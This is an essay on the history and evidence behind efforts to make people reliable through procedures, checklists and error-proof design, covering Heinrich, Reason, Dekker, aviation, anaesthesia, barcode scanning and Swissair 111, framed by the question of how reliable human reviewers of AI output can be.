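# Making people reliable through procedure: why it has often failed, and what that means for human checks on AI

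## How people came to be treated as the unreliable part

For more than a century, organisations that run dangerous or costly work have tried to remove human error through procedures, which are written instructions for how to do a task. Examples include checklists and rules that require a second person to check the first person's work. Some of these measures saved many lives, others had no measurable effect, and a few left people less able to cope when events departed from the plan. Whether procedures can make people reliable has become a question again now that companies and governments count on people to check the work of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because the value of those checks depends on how reliable the people are.

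### Taylor, Heinrich and the careless worker

Much of the approach goes back to Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer. Workmen of his day learned a job by watching the men around them, so a trade might have forty, fifty or a hundred ways of doing the same thing. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) argued that one of these ways is always quicker and better than the rest, and that finding it requires closely studying and timing each motion. Later writers usually call this the "one best way", though Taylor's own phrase was "one best method".

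Taylor's scheme took the planning of work away from the people who did it. Managers were to prepare almost every act of the workman, because Taylor believed that the man best suited to a job was generally incapable of understanding the science behind it. Earlier managers had looked for the right man and left the method to him, but Taylor wrote that "in the future the system must be first". He was after output more than safety, but a firm with an official best method also has a standard against which to find workers at fault. In the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Global Concept* (2019), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown as an airline pilot, traces the belief that safety comes from obedience to detailed rules back to Taylor.

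Psychologists of the same period looked for the cause of accidents in the worker. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, cites Vernon, an Oxford psychologist who studied 50,000 injuries and blamed them mainly on carelessness and inattention. Others held that certain people were "accident-prone". Some workers do have more accidents than chance would predict, but nobody could separate the effect of the person from the effect of working night shifts and busy hours, and the theory lost its scientific standing.

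Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company in Connecticut, attributed 88% of industrial accidents to unsafe acts by people in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He attributed another 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions and considered the remaining 2% unpreventable. He drew on about 12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners.

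The figure depends a good deal on how Heinrich defined a cause. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a talk to insurance actuaries, Heinrich described an employee who removes the guard from the gears of a lathe, against instructions, and gets hurt. Insurers at the time would have classified the injury under machines, then lathes, then gears. Heinrich objected, with some justice, that this didn't help an engineer prevent the next injury, and he wanted the cause recorded as "disregard of instruction". But that entry also leaves out why the employee removed the guard. The guard may have jammed the work, or a foreman may have wanted more pieces per hour, and an engineer who knew the reason could have done something about it.

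Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, made the fullest case against the number. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), he pointed out that Heinrich charged each accident either to a person or to a mechanical condition, never to both. Studies that allowed more than one cause got very different results. Among 91,773 injuries reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, investigators found hazardous conditions in 92% of the non-fatal cases and unsafe acts in 93%. A clerk who had to choose one cause for each of those cases could have produced almost any ratio. Manuele added that insurance claims rarely recorded causes and that nobody has been able to find Heinrich's original files. Critics quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* add that supervisors wrote many of the accident reports, and some had an interest in blaming the worker. One critic thought Heinrich was probably "accurately reporting bad data".

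Busch (2019) defended Heinrich in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, arguing that modern critics pick the quotations that suit them and seldom ask why Heinrich's choices made sense to him, although they demand that courtesy for workers who have accidents. Early in his career, Heinrich put great weight on machine guards and safer premises. The rival rule, which Manuele favours, attributes 85% of problems to the system and 15% to the worker, but it is no better supported. Manuele says his own reading of more than 1,700 incident reports bears it out, yet he found the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them. The Pennsylvania finding is more useful: most accidents involve both a person's act and a hazardous condition, and the share attributed to people depends heavily on the rules for counting.

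### From crew error to *To Err Is Human*

Wartime studies of cockpit mistakes persuaded some engineers to change the equipment instead of the pilot, but the habit of counting human failures continued. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) cites surveys that blamed crews for more than 70% of aviation incidents, and people for between 70% and 82% of incidents during anaesthesia. Cook and Woods wrote that such numbers led both professionals and the public to see a "human error problem". The usual response was to enforce standard practices and automate more of the work.

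A figure of 70% is a poor measure of how unreliable people are. Pilots and anaesthetists take part in nearly everything that happens in a cockpit or an operating theatre, so they will be involved in most of the failures there and most of the recoveries. A survey of incidents leaves out the flights on which somebody noticed a fault in time to prevent one.

*To Err Is Human* (2000), first released in 1999 by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Even the lower figure was slightly higher than the number of deaths from road accidents. The committee had no national count, so it started from two studies of adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care and not by the patient's illness. In Colorado and Utah, adverse events occurred in 2.9% of hospital stays and 6.6% of them led to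 death; in New York, the figures were 3.7% and 13.6%. Applied to the 33.6 million admissions of 1997, these rates give roughly 64,000 and 169,000 deaths. The committee counted only the deaths that it attributed to error, which reduced the totals to 44,000 and 98,000.

Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the studies' death rates, which differ by a factor of two, so neither figure should be read as a precise count. AHRQ PSNet's *To Err Is Human*, a page on the US government's patient safety site, credits the report with putting medical mistakes on the public agenda "whether one believes these numbers or not".

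The Institute of Medicine committee concluded that hospitals had to make the system safer, not that doctors and nurses were to blame. "The problem is not bad people", it wrote. One of its examples was stocking wards with full-strength drugs that are toxic unless someone dilutes them. The committee drew on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of accidents is discussed later, and the British psychologist James Reason.

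### Reason's vocabulary

To illustrate Reason's terms, suppose a parent gets up at night to give a feverish child a dose of medicine.

The parent may reach for the children's bottle and pick up the adult one beside it. Reason calls this a slip, because the plan was right but the action went wrong. If the parent forgets having given a dose two hours earlier and gives another, that is a lapse, a failure of memory. In a mistake, the action follows the plan, but the plan is wrong. A parent who believes that a higher fever calls for a double dose, and carefully measures one out, has made a mistake. If the instructions call for the measuring syringe, but it is in the dishwasher and the parent knowingly uses a kitchen spoon instead, that is a violation, a deliberate departure from a procedure. People often commit violations to get the work done, with no wish to cause harm.

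These distinctions matter to anyone who checks another person's work. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason held that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and lapses, because it is not always obvious what the right plan would have been. A second parent watching from the doorway can see that the bottle is wrong, but has to know the right dose to notice a wrong one.

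All four are what Reason (2000), in *Human error*, called active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions lie behind them and come from the decisions of designers, builders, managers and people who write procedures. In the example, a manufacturer sells two strengths of medicine in nearly identical bottles and prints the dose in tiny type, and the family keeps both bottles on one shelf. These arrangements can go years without causing harm, until a tired person opens the cupboard in the dark.

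Reason's best-known image joins the two by comparing a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. The household has several slices: the label, the syringe, a note on the fridge with the time of the last dose, and the other parent. On most nights one of them stops the error. The child gets too much medicine on the night when the label is smudged, the syringe is dirty, nobody has written the note and the other parent is asleep. Each cause is necessary but not sufficient on its own, as Reason had written earlier in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990).

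On this view, telling one parent to be more careful does little to prevent the next tired parent's mistake, whereas a different bottle helps all of them. Reason supported this by observing that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is present. He also cited a finding from aircraft maintenance, where assessors judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless.

The model became so popular that, according to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, one safety expert recalled a conference where six speakers in a row showed the diagram. The paper describes the holes as opening and closing at random, which can be misleading. In the household, one exhausting week explains the dirty syringe, the missing note and the sleeping parent, so the holes do not line up by chance. If the same pressure makes a hole in every slice, adding another slice helps less than the diagram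 suggests. Dekker, in his chapter for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, adds that the model cannot show how defences wear away over time.

### Error as a verdict

People use "human error" to name a cause, but Cook and Woods argued that it is also a judgement, which people seldom make until something has gone wrong or nearly so. People who make it claim that someone's performance was plainly flawed and that it led directly to the bad outcome. Knowing the outcome makes both claims easier to believe.

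A hospital case from Cook and Woods shows how hard the two claims can be to establish. An elderly patient with heart disease and diabetes needed urgent surgery for a clot that threatened an arm. The anaesthetist found a blood pressure of 210/120 and gave drugs to lower it, but it fell much further than intended. The patient survived, but tests later showed a heart attack. Colleagues who reviewed the case thought that the anaesthetist had judged the volume of fluid in the patient's blood vessels to be high when it was low. The anaesthetist had missed two clues, a very high blood sugar and an earlier dose of a diuretic, but so had the doctors who saw the patient first. Many of the anaesthetist's other actions suited the case as it unfolded. The tests also could not establish that the heart attack came after the fall in pressure, and it might have begun in the emergency room.

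So the gap in the anaesthetist's understanding was real, even though we are judging it in hindsight. But the label tends to end the inquiry. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 complained, in a passage that Manuele quotes, that many investigations find the technical fault, connect it to some form of "operator error", and stop. The organisation then repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person, and believes it has solved the problem.

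### Brittleness

Suppose the family, after its bad night, writes a rule: one full syringe from the white bottle, no more than once every six hours, with the time noted on the fridge. The rule prevents most of the slips and lapses, and for months it works. Then the pharmacy supplies a white bottle of medicine that is twice as strong. A parent who worked out the dose afresh each time would probably read the label, but one who follows the rule gives double the dose without breaking it.

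Brittleness means performing well in foreseen conditions and failing abruptly outside them. Any attempt to make people reliable through procedure risks brittleness, because a rule that removes variation in ordinary conditions may also remove the ability to cope with extraordinary ones. Reason observed that most managers treat human variability as something to eliminate. He thought the safest organisations treat it as one of their main safeguards, because people keep adjusting to events, though nobody notices the adjustments that succeed.

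Dekker accepts that rules save effort and make work predictable, but warns that they leave people unprepared for situations the rules do not fit. He cites research on the Mann Gulch forest fire and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire, in which some people survived by breaking the rules while others obeyed and died. Two disasters are too few to show how often this happens, and they leave out the emergencies in which obedience saved lives. A fair comparison is hard because a rule's benefits show up in everyday error counts, while the harm it does may appear only once in a decade.

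Researchers have responded to the puzzle in four ways. Some would design the procedure and the task so that the right action is easy and the wrong one difficult or impossible. Others hold that no procedure fully covers real work, and would support the people who adapt procedures to it. A third group studies organisations as a whole, focusing on the few that run hazardous operations for years with very few serious accidents. A fourth group, Perrow and his followers, accepts that accidents will happen in some systems whatever anyone does, which raises the question of whether to run those systems at all.

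The choice between these views matters in practice for human verification, in which a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect and can reject it. When a reviewer approves faulty AI work, a manager who sees only human error will send the reviewer for retraining. A manager who takes the other view might redesign the screen, give the reviewer more time and authority, or decide that such work should never depend on one person's approval.

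## The case for fixed procedures and error-proof design

People who favour fixed procedures point out that memory and attention fail in predictable ways. People lose their place when a colleague asks them a question halfway through a task, and someone who has checked a switch a thousand times may see it in its usual position when it is in another. Skill does little to prevent these errors. They conclude that an organisation that has learned how to do a job safely should write the method down, train everyone in it and insist that they use it.

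Degani and Wiener (1994) wrote in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* that a procedure should specify the order of the steps, who does the task, when and how they do it, and what feedback will confirm each action. Two pilots who have never met can then fly together, because each knows what the other will do. According to Degani and Wiener, airlines believed in this so firmly that they expected a flight to continue smoothly even if another qualified pilot replaced one of the crew in mid-air.

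The argument also depends on future errors resembling past ones, because otherwise rules based on past errors would be of little use. In a 1988 essay for the Flight Safety Foundation, G. M. Bruggink thought that they do. American investigators had examined about 214,000 civil aircraft accidents in fifty years, and he found it hard to imagine a human error that none of them had already seen. Even Dekker, who thinks many industries now have too many rules, grants that regulation and standardisation made work much safer during the twentieth century.

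### Checklists and the pilots who skip them

The pilot's checklist dates from a crash in October 1935, when the US Army was testing Boeing's Model 299, a four-engined bomber, at Wright Field in Ohio. The crew took off without releasing the gust lock, which stops the wind from moving the control surfaces of a parked aircraft. The bomber climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two men, including the pilot, Major Ployer Hill. Hill was an experienced test pilot, so more training was not an obvious remedy. Instead, Army pilots drew up short written lists of what to check at each stage of a flight.

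The Army later bought thousands of the bombers, which it called the B-17. By the usual account, the first dozen flew 1.8 million miles without a serious accident. But they were flown by a small group of experienced crews, and everyone knew about the gust lock by then, so nobody can say how much of that record was due to the checklists.

A 1987 study by Les Lautman and Peter Gallimore of Boeing covered 93 accidents between 1977 and 1984 that destroyed a jet airliner. According to Degani and Wiener, the study found that the leading crew-caused factor was "pilot deviation from basic operational procedures", at 33%, followed by inadequate cross-checking by the second crew member, at 26%. Poor flying skill accounted for only 4%. Some later accounts wrongly say that deviation was a primary factor in almost 100 accidents, which is roughly the total number studied.

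Bruggink cites a Boeing study from the same year that compared 347 airlines over ten years. The 16% with worse than average rates of crew-caused accidents had over 80% of the accidents. The study attributed the better airlines' records to managers who enforced sound procedures beyond the legal minimum. That may be true, but accidents are so rare that many airlines would have had none in ten years however they behaved, so a minority was bound to account for most of the total.

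The crash of a DC-8 cargo aircraft at Detroit in January 1983 is a more vivid example of why discipline matters. The crew took off with the tail trim still set for the previous landing, the aircraft pitched up and rolled, and all three men died. Investigators concluded that following any one of six separate requirements should have alerted the crew to the setting, but all six depended on the same three people. The two pilots might have been tired, and about a minute before takeoff the captain let the second officer, who had failed to qualify as a DC-8 co-pilot, take the co-pilot's seat and fly. Bruggink doubted that it was the first time they had been so casual.

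His doubt leads to the main objection to accident statistics of this sort. Degani and Wiener point out that managers seldom see deviations on flights that end well, so nobody can tell from the accident files how common they are. Suppose crews deviated on 33% of the flights that crashed. If they deviate on 5% of safe flights, a flight with a deviation is about nine times as likely to crash as one without. If they deviate on 33% of safe flights too, the deviation makes no difference to the risk. Accident investigators supply only the percentage for flights that crashed.

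In 2014 a Gulfstream business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board, after its crew tried to take off with the gust lock on, as the crew of the Model 299 had done. Recorded flight data showed that the same two pilots had skipped the full check of the flight controls, which would have revealed the lock, before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. They skipped it so often that the omission was almost useless for predicting the accident. But the check would have prevented the crash, and a supporter of fixed procedures can fairly answer that the reason to do it every time is to catch the one flight when the lock is on.

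Degani and Wiener wanted investigators to ask why a responsible pilot had deviated from a procedure and whether the procedure suited the work, because they did not think discipline alone would stop pilots from deviating. At one airline, company policy had captains say goodbye to passengers at the cockpit door, because the marketing department wanted it. A captain who followed this policy left the first officer to run most of the final checklist alone, although two pilots would normally have done it together.

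### Changing the equipment

Other members of this school would change the task rather than the person. In 1943 Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field, had to find out why pilots of several aircraft types kept retracting the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, recounts that Chapanis immediately noticed that the two controls were side by side and nearly identical. On the C-47 transport the controls were apart and worked differently, and its co-pilots never made the mistake. As a quick fix, the wheel control on several types of aircraft was fitted with a small rubber-tyred wheel and the flap control with a wedge, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

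According to Roscoe, pilots of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels by mistake, and the shaped controls became standard worldwide after the war. Roscoe wrote largely from memory and correspondence and gives no counts, so "never" and "stopped" may be slight exaggerations. Still, carelessness can't easily explain the difference from the C-47, because the careless pilots would all have had to fly other aircraft.

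Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who worked at the same airfield, collected such errors on a larger scale. For their 1947 study, they gathered 460 errors in operating aircraft controls from interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022). Dekker notes that practically all Army Air Force pilots, whatever their experience, reported making errors with the controls. Fitts and Jones concluded that designers could eliminate a large proportion of "pilot-error" accidents by fitting the equipment to the people who used it.

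A companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covered 270 errors in reading instruments. Fitts and Jones asked pilots for detailed, anonymous accounts of an error they had made or seen. The most common single error was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, with 36 cases. Altimeters of the time had more than one pointer, and pilots had to combine the readings in their heads. Another 47 cases were reversals, in which a pilot read a dial the wrong way round and then made the problem worse by trying to correct it.

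Only about 4% of the cases involved forgetting to look at an instrument, the kind of failure a checklist addresses. Pilots were asked about errors in reading and interpreting instruments, so they probably told fewer stories about forgetting. Volunteered stories also cannot establish how often an error happens. But they show that the same dials misled both novices and veterans, which is evidence against trying to solve the problem by choosing better pilots.

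### Why a constraint needs no vigilance

A shaped lever makes a pilot less likely to pull the wrong one, but the mistake is still possible. On anaesthetic machines, engineers have made some mistakes physically impossible. Nautilus' *The Tricks Used by Pilots, Surgeons & Engineers to Overcome Human Error* (2015) gives the example of gas hoses with incompatible fittings, so that nobody can attach another gas's hose where the oxygen hose belongs.

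Compare this with a rule that tells the anaesthetist to check the label before connecting a hose. For the rule to protect the patient, the anaesthetist must:

1. know the rule;
2. remember it at that moment;
3. look at the label;
4. read what is printed there and not what they expect to see;
5. stop if it is wrong.

Suppose that each step succeeds 999 times in 1,000 and that failures are independent. The probability that all five succeed is then 0.999⁵, or about 0.995, so the check fails roughly once in 200 connections. Most of those failures do no harm, because the hose is nearly always the right one. But anaesthetists cannot tell in advance when it will be wrong, so they have to take the same care every time, even after hundreds of correct labels in a row have made looking seem a waste of effort.

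When the fittings are incompatible, an anaesthetist who picks up the wrong hose can't attach it to the outlet, and so discovers the error before any gas flows. None of the five steps has to succeed, and a tired beginner gets the same protection as an alert expert. The engineers who chose the shapes and the technicians who installed the outlets still had to be careful, but they could do their work once, without a patient on the table, and test the result.

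Constraints can fail too. If a builder crosses two pipes behind the wall, the hoses will still fit their outlets but deliver the wrong gas, and staff who trust the fittings may be slow to suspect it. On the Gulfstream at Bedford, the gust lock was designed to keep the throttles from moving far enough for a takeoff, but they still moved far enough for the crew to start down the runway.

The number of lives the connectors saved is also hard to measure. Nautilus quotes an anaesthesiologist, Lee Fleisher, as saying the accident rate fell more than fifty-fold, and another common estimate is that deaths fell by 90%. Neither figure isolates the effect of the connectors, because anaesthetists also adopted better handovers and alarms for disconnected breathing tubes during the same period. The argument for connectors therefore rests more on how they work than on any count of lives saved.

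Boeing tried to build something similar into the checklist itself. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit skipped the taxi checklist, read the next one and took off without extending the flaps, and 156 people died. A paper checklist doesn't show whether the crew has skipped the one before it. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) explains that the screen on the Boeing 777 displays the next unfinished checklist and keeps a box on the first unfinished item. For some items, sensors detect whether the crew has moved the control, and the word "complete" appears only when every item is done.

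To estimate the benefit, Boorman and a colleague at Boeing studied 81 accidents in which checklist errors might have played a part. For each one, they multiplied the probability that such an error had occurred by the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. For example, an accident with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would count as 0.3 of an accident prevented. The total was 15.2 for the 777's system and 8.3 for a simpler version without sensors. These figures rest on the judgements of two people who worked on the product, and Boorman concedes that they were not impartial. He also acknowledges that the system doesn't warn a crew who forget to open the checklists before a critical phase of flight.

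### Procedures that start from symptoms

Nuclear engineers faced a harder version of the problem, because they could not list every emergency in advance. Before 1979, an emergency procedure at an American plant typically dealt with one event, such as a broken steam pipe or a leak of cooling water. Operators had to work out which event it was and then find the procedure for it. If they misdiagnosed it, they could follow every step correctly and still make matters worse, which is what Reason calls a mistake.

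After operators misjudged the state of the reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US regulator had the industry rewrite its emergency procedures. The new procedures start from symptoms. Operators monitor a few functions that keep any reactor safe, such as stopping the nuclear reaction, keeping enough cooling water in the core and removing heat from it. Each function has measurable signs of trouble and a response to them. If the core is getting hotter and the water level is falling, operators start restoring cooling before they know whether a pipe has burst or a valve has stuck, and look for the cause as they go.

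Procedures based on protecting a reactor's vital functions let operators respond sensibly to an event that nobody thought to list. A reactor has few vital functions but an enormous number of ways to lose them, especially when two faults occur together. Many plants also kept procedures for particular events, since knowing the cause leads to a better recovery, and had operators monitor the vital functions at the same time. The approach still assumes that the gauges are right and that the equipment for the response is available, and a plant that loses all electrical power may lose both.

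Degani and Wiener accepted that no set of procedures will be complete. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems, and with them the normal means of steering, near Sioux City, Iowa. The captain asked the flight engineer for the procedure, and the engineer replied, "There is none." The crew found an unorthodox way to control the aircraft, and well over half the passengers survived the crash landing. Degani and Wiener saw such cases as the reason to keep people in the system, and they warned managers against writing so many rules that pilots stop thinking.

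### What nurses did with the barcode scanner

Barcode scanning in hospitals looks like a constraint. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the label on the medicine, and an alert appears if they do not match the prescription. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines how nurses at five American hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, attended hospital meetings and took part in a formal analysis of how the process could fail. They also studied a month of computer records from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

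They found 15 types of workaround, which are violations in the sense used earlier, and 31 probable causes. Some nurses skipped the scan of the patient. Others recorded a medicine as taken before the patient had swallowed it. Several copied patients' wristbands, attached the copies to carts, doorframes, clipboards or their own belts, and scanned those instead. The computer only compares barcodes, so it can't distinguish a copy on a doorframe from the wristband on the patient. Nobody can get around a gas fitting this way, because the fitting is part of the hose, while a wristband only represents the patient.

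Most of the causes were practical problems that had little to do with laziness. Computer carts did not fit through some doors, batteries died, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. On some packages, a sticker reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode. The pharmacy sometimes sent two small tablets when the scanner would accept only one large one.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. These figures don't measure how often nurses worked around the system. A nurse can scan a copied wristband without an override, and the designers intended nurses to use overrides for problems such as a torn label. Nurses gave a barcode that would not scan as the reason for 24,620 of the 31,772 medicine overrides.

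A hospital could remove the override so that nurses could not bypass the scanner, but then a torn label might keep an urgent drug from a patient. With the override, safety still depends on the nurse's judgement, much as it would under a written rule. The scanner may also have weakened that judgement, because some nurses trusted it to catch any error and stopped reading the labels.

Koppel and colleagues treated each workaround as a sign of where the design needed work, not as a reason to give up scanning. In one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led nurses to change the medicine or the patient, nearly four for every thousand scans. The researchers doubted that repeating the rules or adding more would help, and wrote that "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines, and the manufacturers changed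 some of their hardware and software in response to the findings.

That reply is partly persuasive, but Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, so they could not say which workarounds most needed fixing. Some may even have protected patients. Redesign has not solved the problem either. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found that a poor fit between the equipment and clinical work could still easily undermine the gain in accuracy. Koppel and colleagues had predicted new workarounds with each change in technology, workflow or type of patient, so a hospital that relies on redesign has to keep watching how its nurses work.

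## The case that safe work depends on adapting procedures

Koppel and colleagues treated the nurses' workarounds as faults in a design that engineers could improve. Other researchers doubt that any design or rulebook will ever cover every situation that arises in the work. They think safety depends largely on people who know when to depart from written procedures, and that managers who try to eliminate every departure can make an organisation more dangerous.

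### Two models of a procedure

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes two models of procedures and safety. Managers seldom state either model openly, but the one they hold affects how they respond when they find people breaking a rule.

| | Procedures as rules to obey | Procedures as resources for action |
|---|---|---|
| What a procedure is | The best thought-out and safest way to do the job | One aid among several, which cannot cover every circumstance |
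| What it takes to apply one | Simple IF-THEN thinking: if this happens, use that checklist | Skill and judgement |
| Where safety comes from | People following procedures | People judging when and how to adapt procedures |
| What managers should do | Teach the procedures and make sure people follow them | Find out why practice differs from the procedure, and help people learn to adapt |

The checklist that airline pilots use before landing illustrates the second model. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the wheels and setting the flaps, and a computer could do them in a fixed order, but Dekker pointed out that no airliner had a fully automated version. How busy the pilots are and what has to come first vary from one landing to the next, so somebody has to decide when to do each item. Even the Boeing 777's electronic checklist leaves this decision to the pilots.

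Dekker did not want people to ignore procedures, but he gave four reasons for doubting that obedience is enough.

### Four arguments against simple obedience

Dekker first argues that safe work may contain just as many violations as work that ends in an accident, which is a stronger form of Degani and Wiener's objection to accident statistics. He offered no count of his own, and some evidence goes against him. *Bending The Rules*, by Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, cites a survey of 1,656 drivers that could compare people who had accidents with people who had none. Drivers who admitted to more deliberate violations had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and exposure to traffic, but drivers who admitted to more errors or lapses did not. The survey relied on self-reports, and a driver who speeds for pleasure is in a different position from a mechanic who lacks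 the right tool. Still, it suggests that violations in ordinary life are not all harmless.

Dekker's second argument is that people often can't follow every rule and still get the job done. When workers in a labour dispute "work to rule", obeying every instruction to the letter, the work slows down or stops. Airline mechanics, his main example, face a similar conflict on ordinary days. An aircraft with a long list of faults may have to leave again within half an hour, or it may be parked far from the base where the parts are. The mechanics improvise, teach each other what works and keep unofficial notes. When a mechanic signs off a repair, the supervisor takes the signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedures, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite the shortages. The supervisor has no reason to ask how the work was done, because the aircraft keep flying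 safely.

This is good evidence that the rulebook and the timetable are incompatible, but it doesn't show which should change. An airline could rewrite a pointless step, or give the mechanics two hours instead of half an hour. Managers don't have to make that choice when mechanics quietly depart from the rulebook to meet the timetable.

Dekker's third argument is that some very safe work, such as that on the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, is barely written down. His fourth is that following rules can get people killed. In 1949, thirteen men died fighting a forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana. According to Dekker, those who died were the ones who followed the rule to carry their tools everywhere. In the usual history, however, the foreman had shouted to his men to drop their tools, so anyone who held on to them was disobeying him. He survived by burning a patch of grass ahead of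 the fire and lying down in the ashes, which nobody had trained him to do. He called the others to join him, but they did not understand what he was doing and ran for the ridge.

The 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea is a clearer case. The emergency instructions told workers to gather in the galley for a head count and wait for orders. Hudson and colleagues report that the accommodation block was in the path of the fireball, and that most of those who complied died. The survivors disobeyed and jumped into the sea.

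Even so, Hudson and colleagues regard violations as more dangerous than slips, lapses or mistakes. Someone who breaks a rule usually assumes that everybody else will do the right thing. A mechanic who doesn't electrically isolate a machine before working on it may come to no harm for years, until a colleague switches the power on by mistake, an error that isolation would have made harmless.

### The double bind

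People who meet a surprise can therefore fail in two ways. They may stick to the procedure when it doesn't fit the situation, and others will blame them for being inflexible. Or they may adapt it without knowing enough, make things worse, and get blamed for disobedience. Dekker calls this a double bind. At the time, people may have no reliable way to tell whether they should follow the procedure or adapt it.

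When a manager punishes departures from procedure more severely, people demand stronger evidence before they adapt. Suppose a crew meets 100 unusual situations, ten of which call for departing from procedure. At present the crew departs in eight of those ten and, wrongly, in nine of the other 90, which makes two failures to adapt and nine bad adaptations. Under stricter enforcement the crew departs in only four of the ten and two of the 90, which makes six failures to adapt and two bad adaptations.

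With these invented numbers, the total falls from eleven failures to eight. If both kinds of failure did equal harm, stricter enforcement would be worthwhile, which favours the first model. But the failures to adapt have tripled, and these may be the deadly ones, since they occur when the procedure no longer fits. Gathering more evidence also takes time, which may be scarce in an emergency.

Dekker proposed making people better at telling the situations apart. If training led the crew to depart in nine of the ten cases and only three of the 90, both kinds of failure would become less common. He cited Goteman, who had noticed that busy airline pilots drop some tasks before others and proposed that airlines decide in advance which tasks to drop and train pilots to do so. But Dekker admitted that nobody yet knew much about how to teach people to adapt well. An organisation that loosens its rules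 before it has such training will get more bad adaptations.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement affects behaviour less than managers expect. Hudson and colleagues describe a survey of 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea installations. Four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking: the expectation that the job would require it, confidence in one's own experience, seeing a chance to take a short cut, and poor planning of the work. Close supervision and the threat of punishment predicted little. The survey covered a single industry and does not show what would have happened without supervision.

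### What would have saved Swissair 111?

Dekker illustrated the double bind with Swissair Flight 111, which crashed into the sea near Halifax, Nova Scotia, on 2 September 1998, killing all 229 people on board. The pilots had smelled something burning and then seen smoke. According to the newspaper article Dekker relied on, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire. Dekker presented the captain as following rules that no longer fit what was happening to the aircraft.

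The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's final report, *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, came out in March 2003, two months after the journal had accepted Dekker's paper. Its timeline is very short. The pilots made an urgent radio call less than four minutes after the first smell and chose Halifax about a minute later. They decided to dump fuel after ten minutes. At thirteen and a half minutes the autopilot disconnected and other systems began to fail, and the flight recorders stopped ninety seconds later.

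Investigators calculated that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had begun the fastest practicable descent at the time of the radio call, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*. The autopilot would have disconnected about five nautical miles from the runway, according to a passage of the report quoted in *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, a post on a pilots' forum. When the recorders stopped, the aircraft would have been about 700 feet above runway level and at least 36 seconds from the runway threshold, and it would have needed about 35 more seconds to land and stop. The pilots would have had to fly this last stretch at night as their systems failed one after another.

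So we can't conclude from the crash that the captain's caution caused 229 deaths. The Board also found that the pilots' preparations, including the decision to dump fuel, were consistent with their not knowing that a fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no detectors. We can hardly expect a crew to adapt to a fire they don't know about. Dekker had partly allowed for this by writing that the pilots were uncertain how badly damaged the aircraft was.

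Part of his argument still holds. The calculated landing was too late by little more than a minute, so a crew with a slightly slower fire might survive by heading straight for the runway instead of finishing the checklists. Landing quickly may be a good policy even though it would not have saved this flight. But the Board found that the crew had no procedure or training for finding the source of the smoke while speeding up their preparations to land. Its concerns included checklists that deal poorly with smoke, and it called for less flammable materials, better fire detection and a coordinated plan for fighting fires in flight. Most of these remedies fit the view that safety comes from better procedures and better equipment.

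### How practice drifts away from the rules

Most departures from procedure build up slowly rather than coming from a single decision in an emergency. Dekker gives several reasons. People write many rules for the worst case, so those rules seem excessive on an ordinary day. Managers can measure punctuality and cost much more easily than how much a short cut has reduced safety. Each short cut that ends well becomes normal practice, so the next one is only a small step further.

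The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a process of this kind at NASA and called it the normalisation of deviance. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of a booster rocket. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the seals. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the damage did not alarm them. The shuttle was experimental, and something unexpected happened on every mission. After a flight with damaged seals, the next would have little damage or none, which persuaded the engineers that they had solved the problem. When damage became frequent, they took the pattern as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

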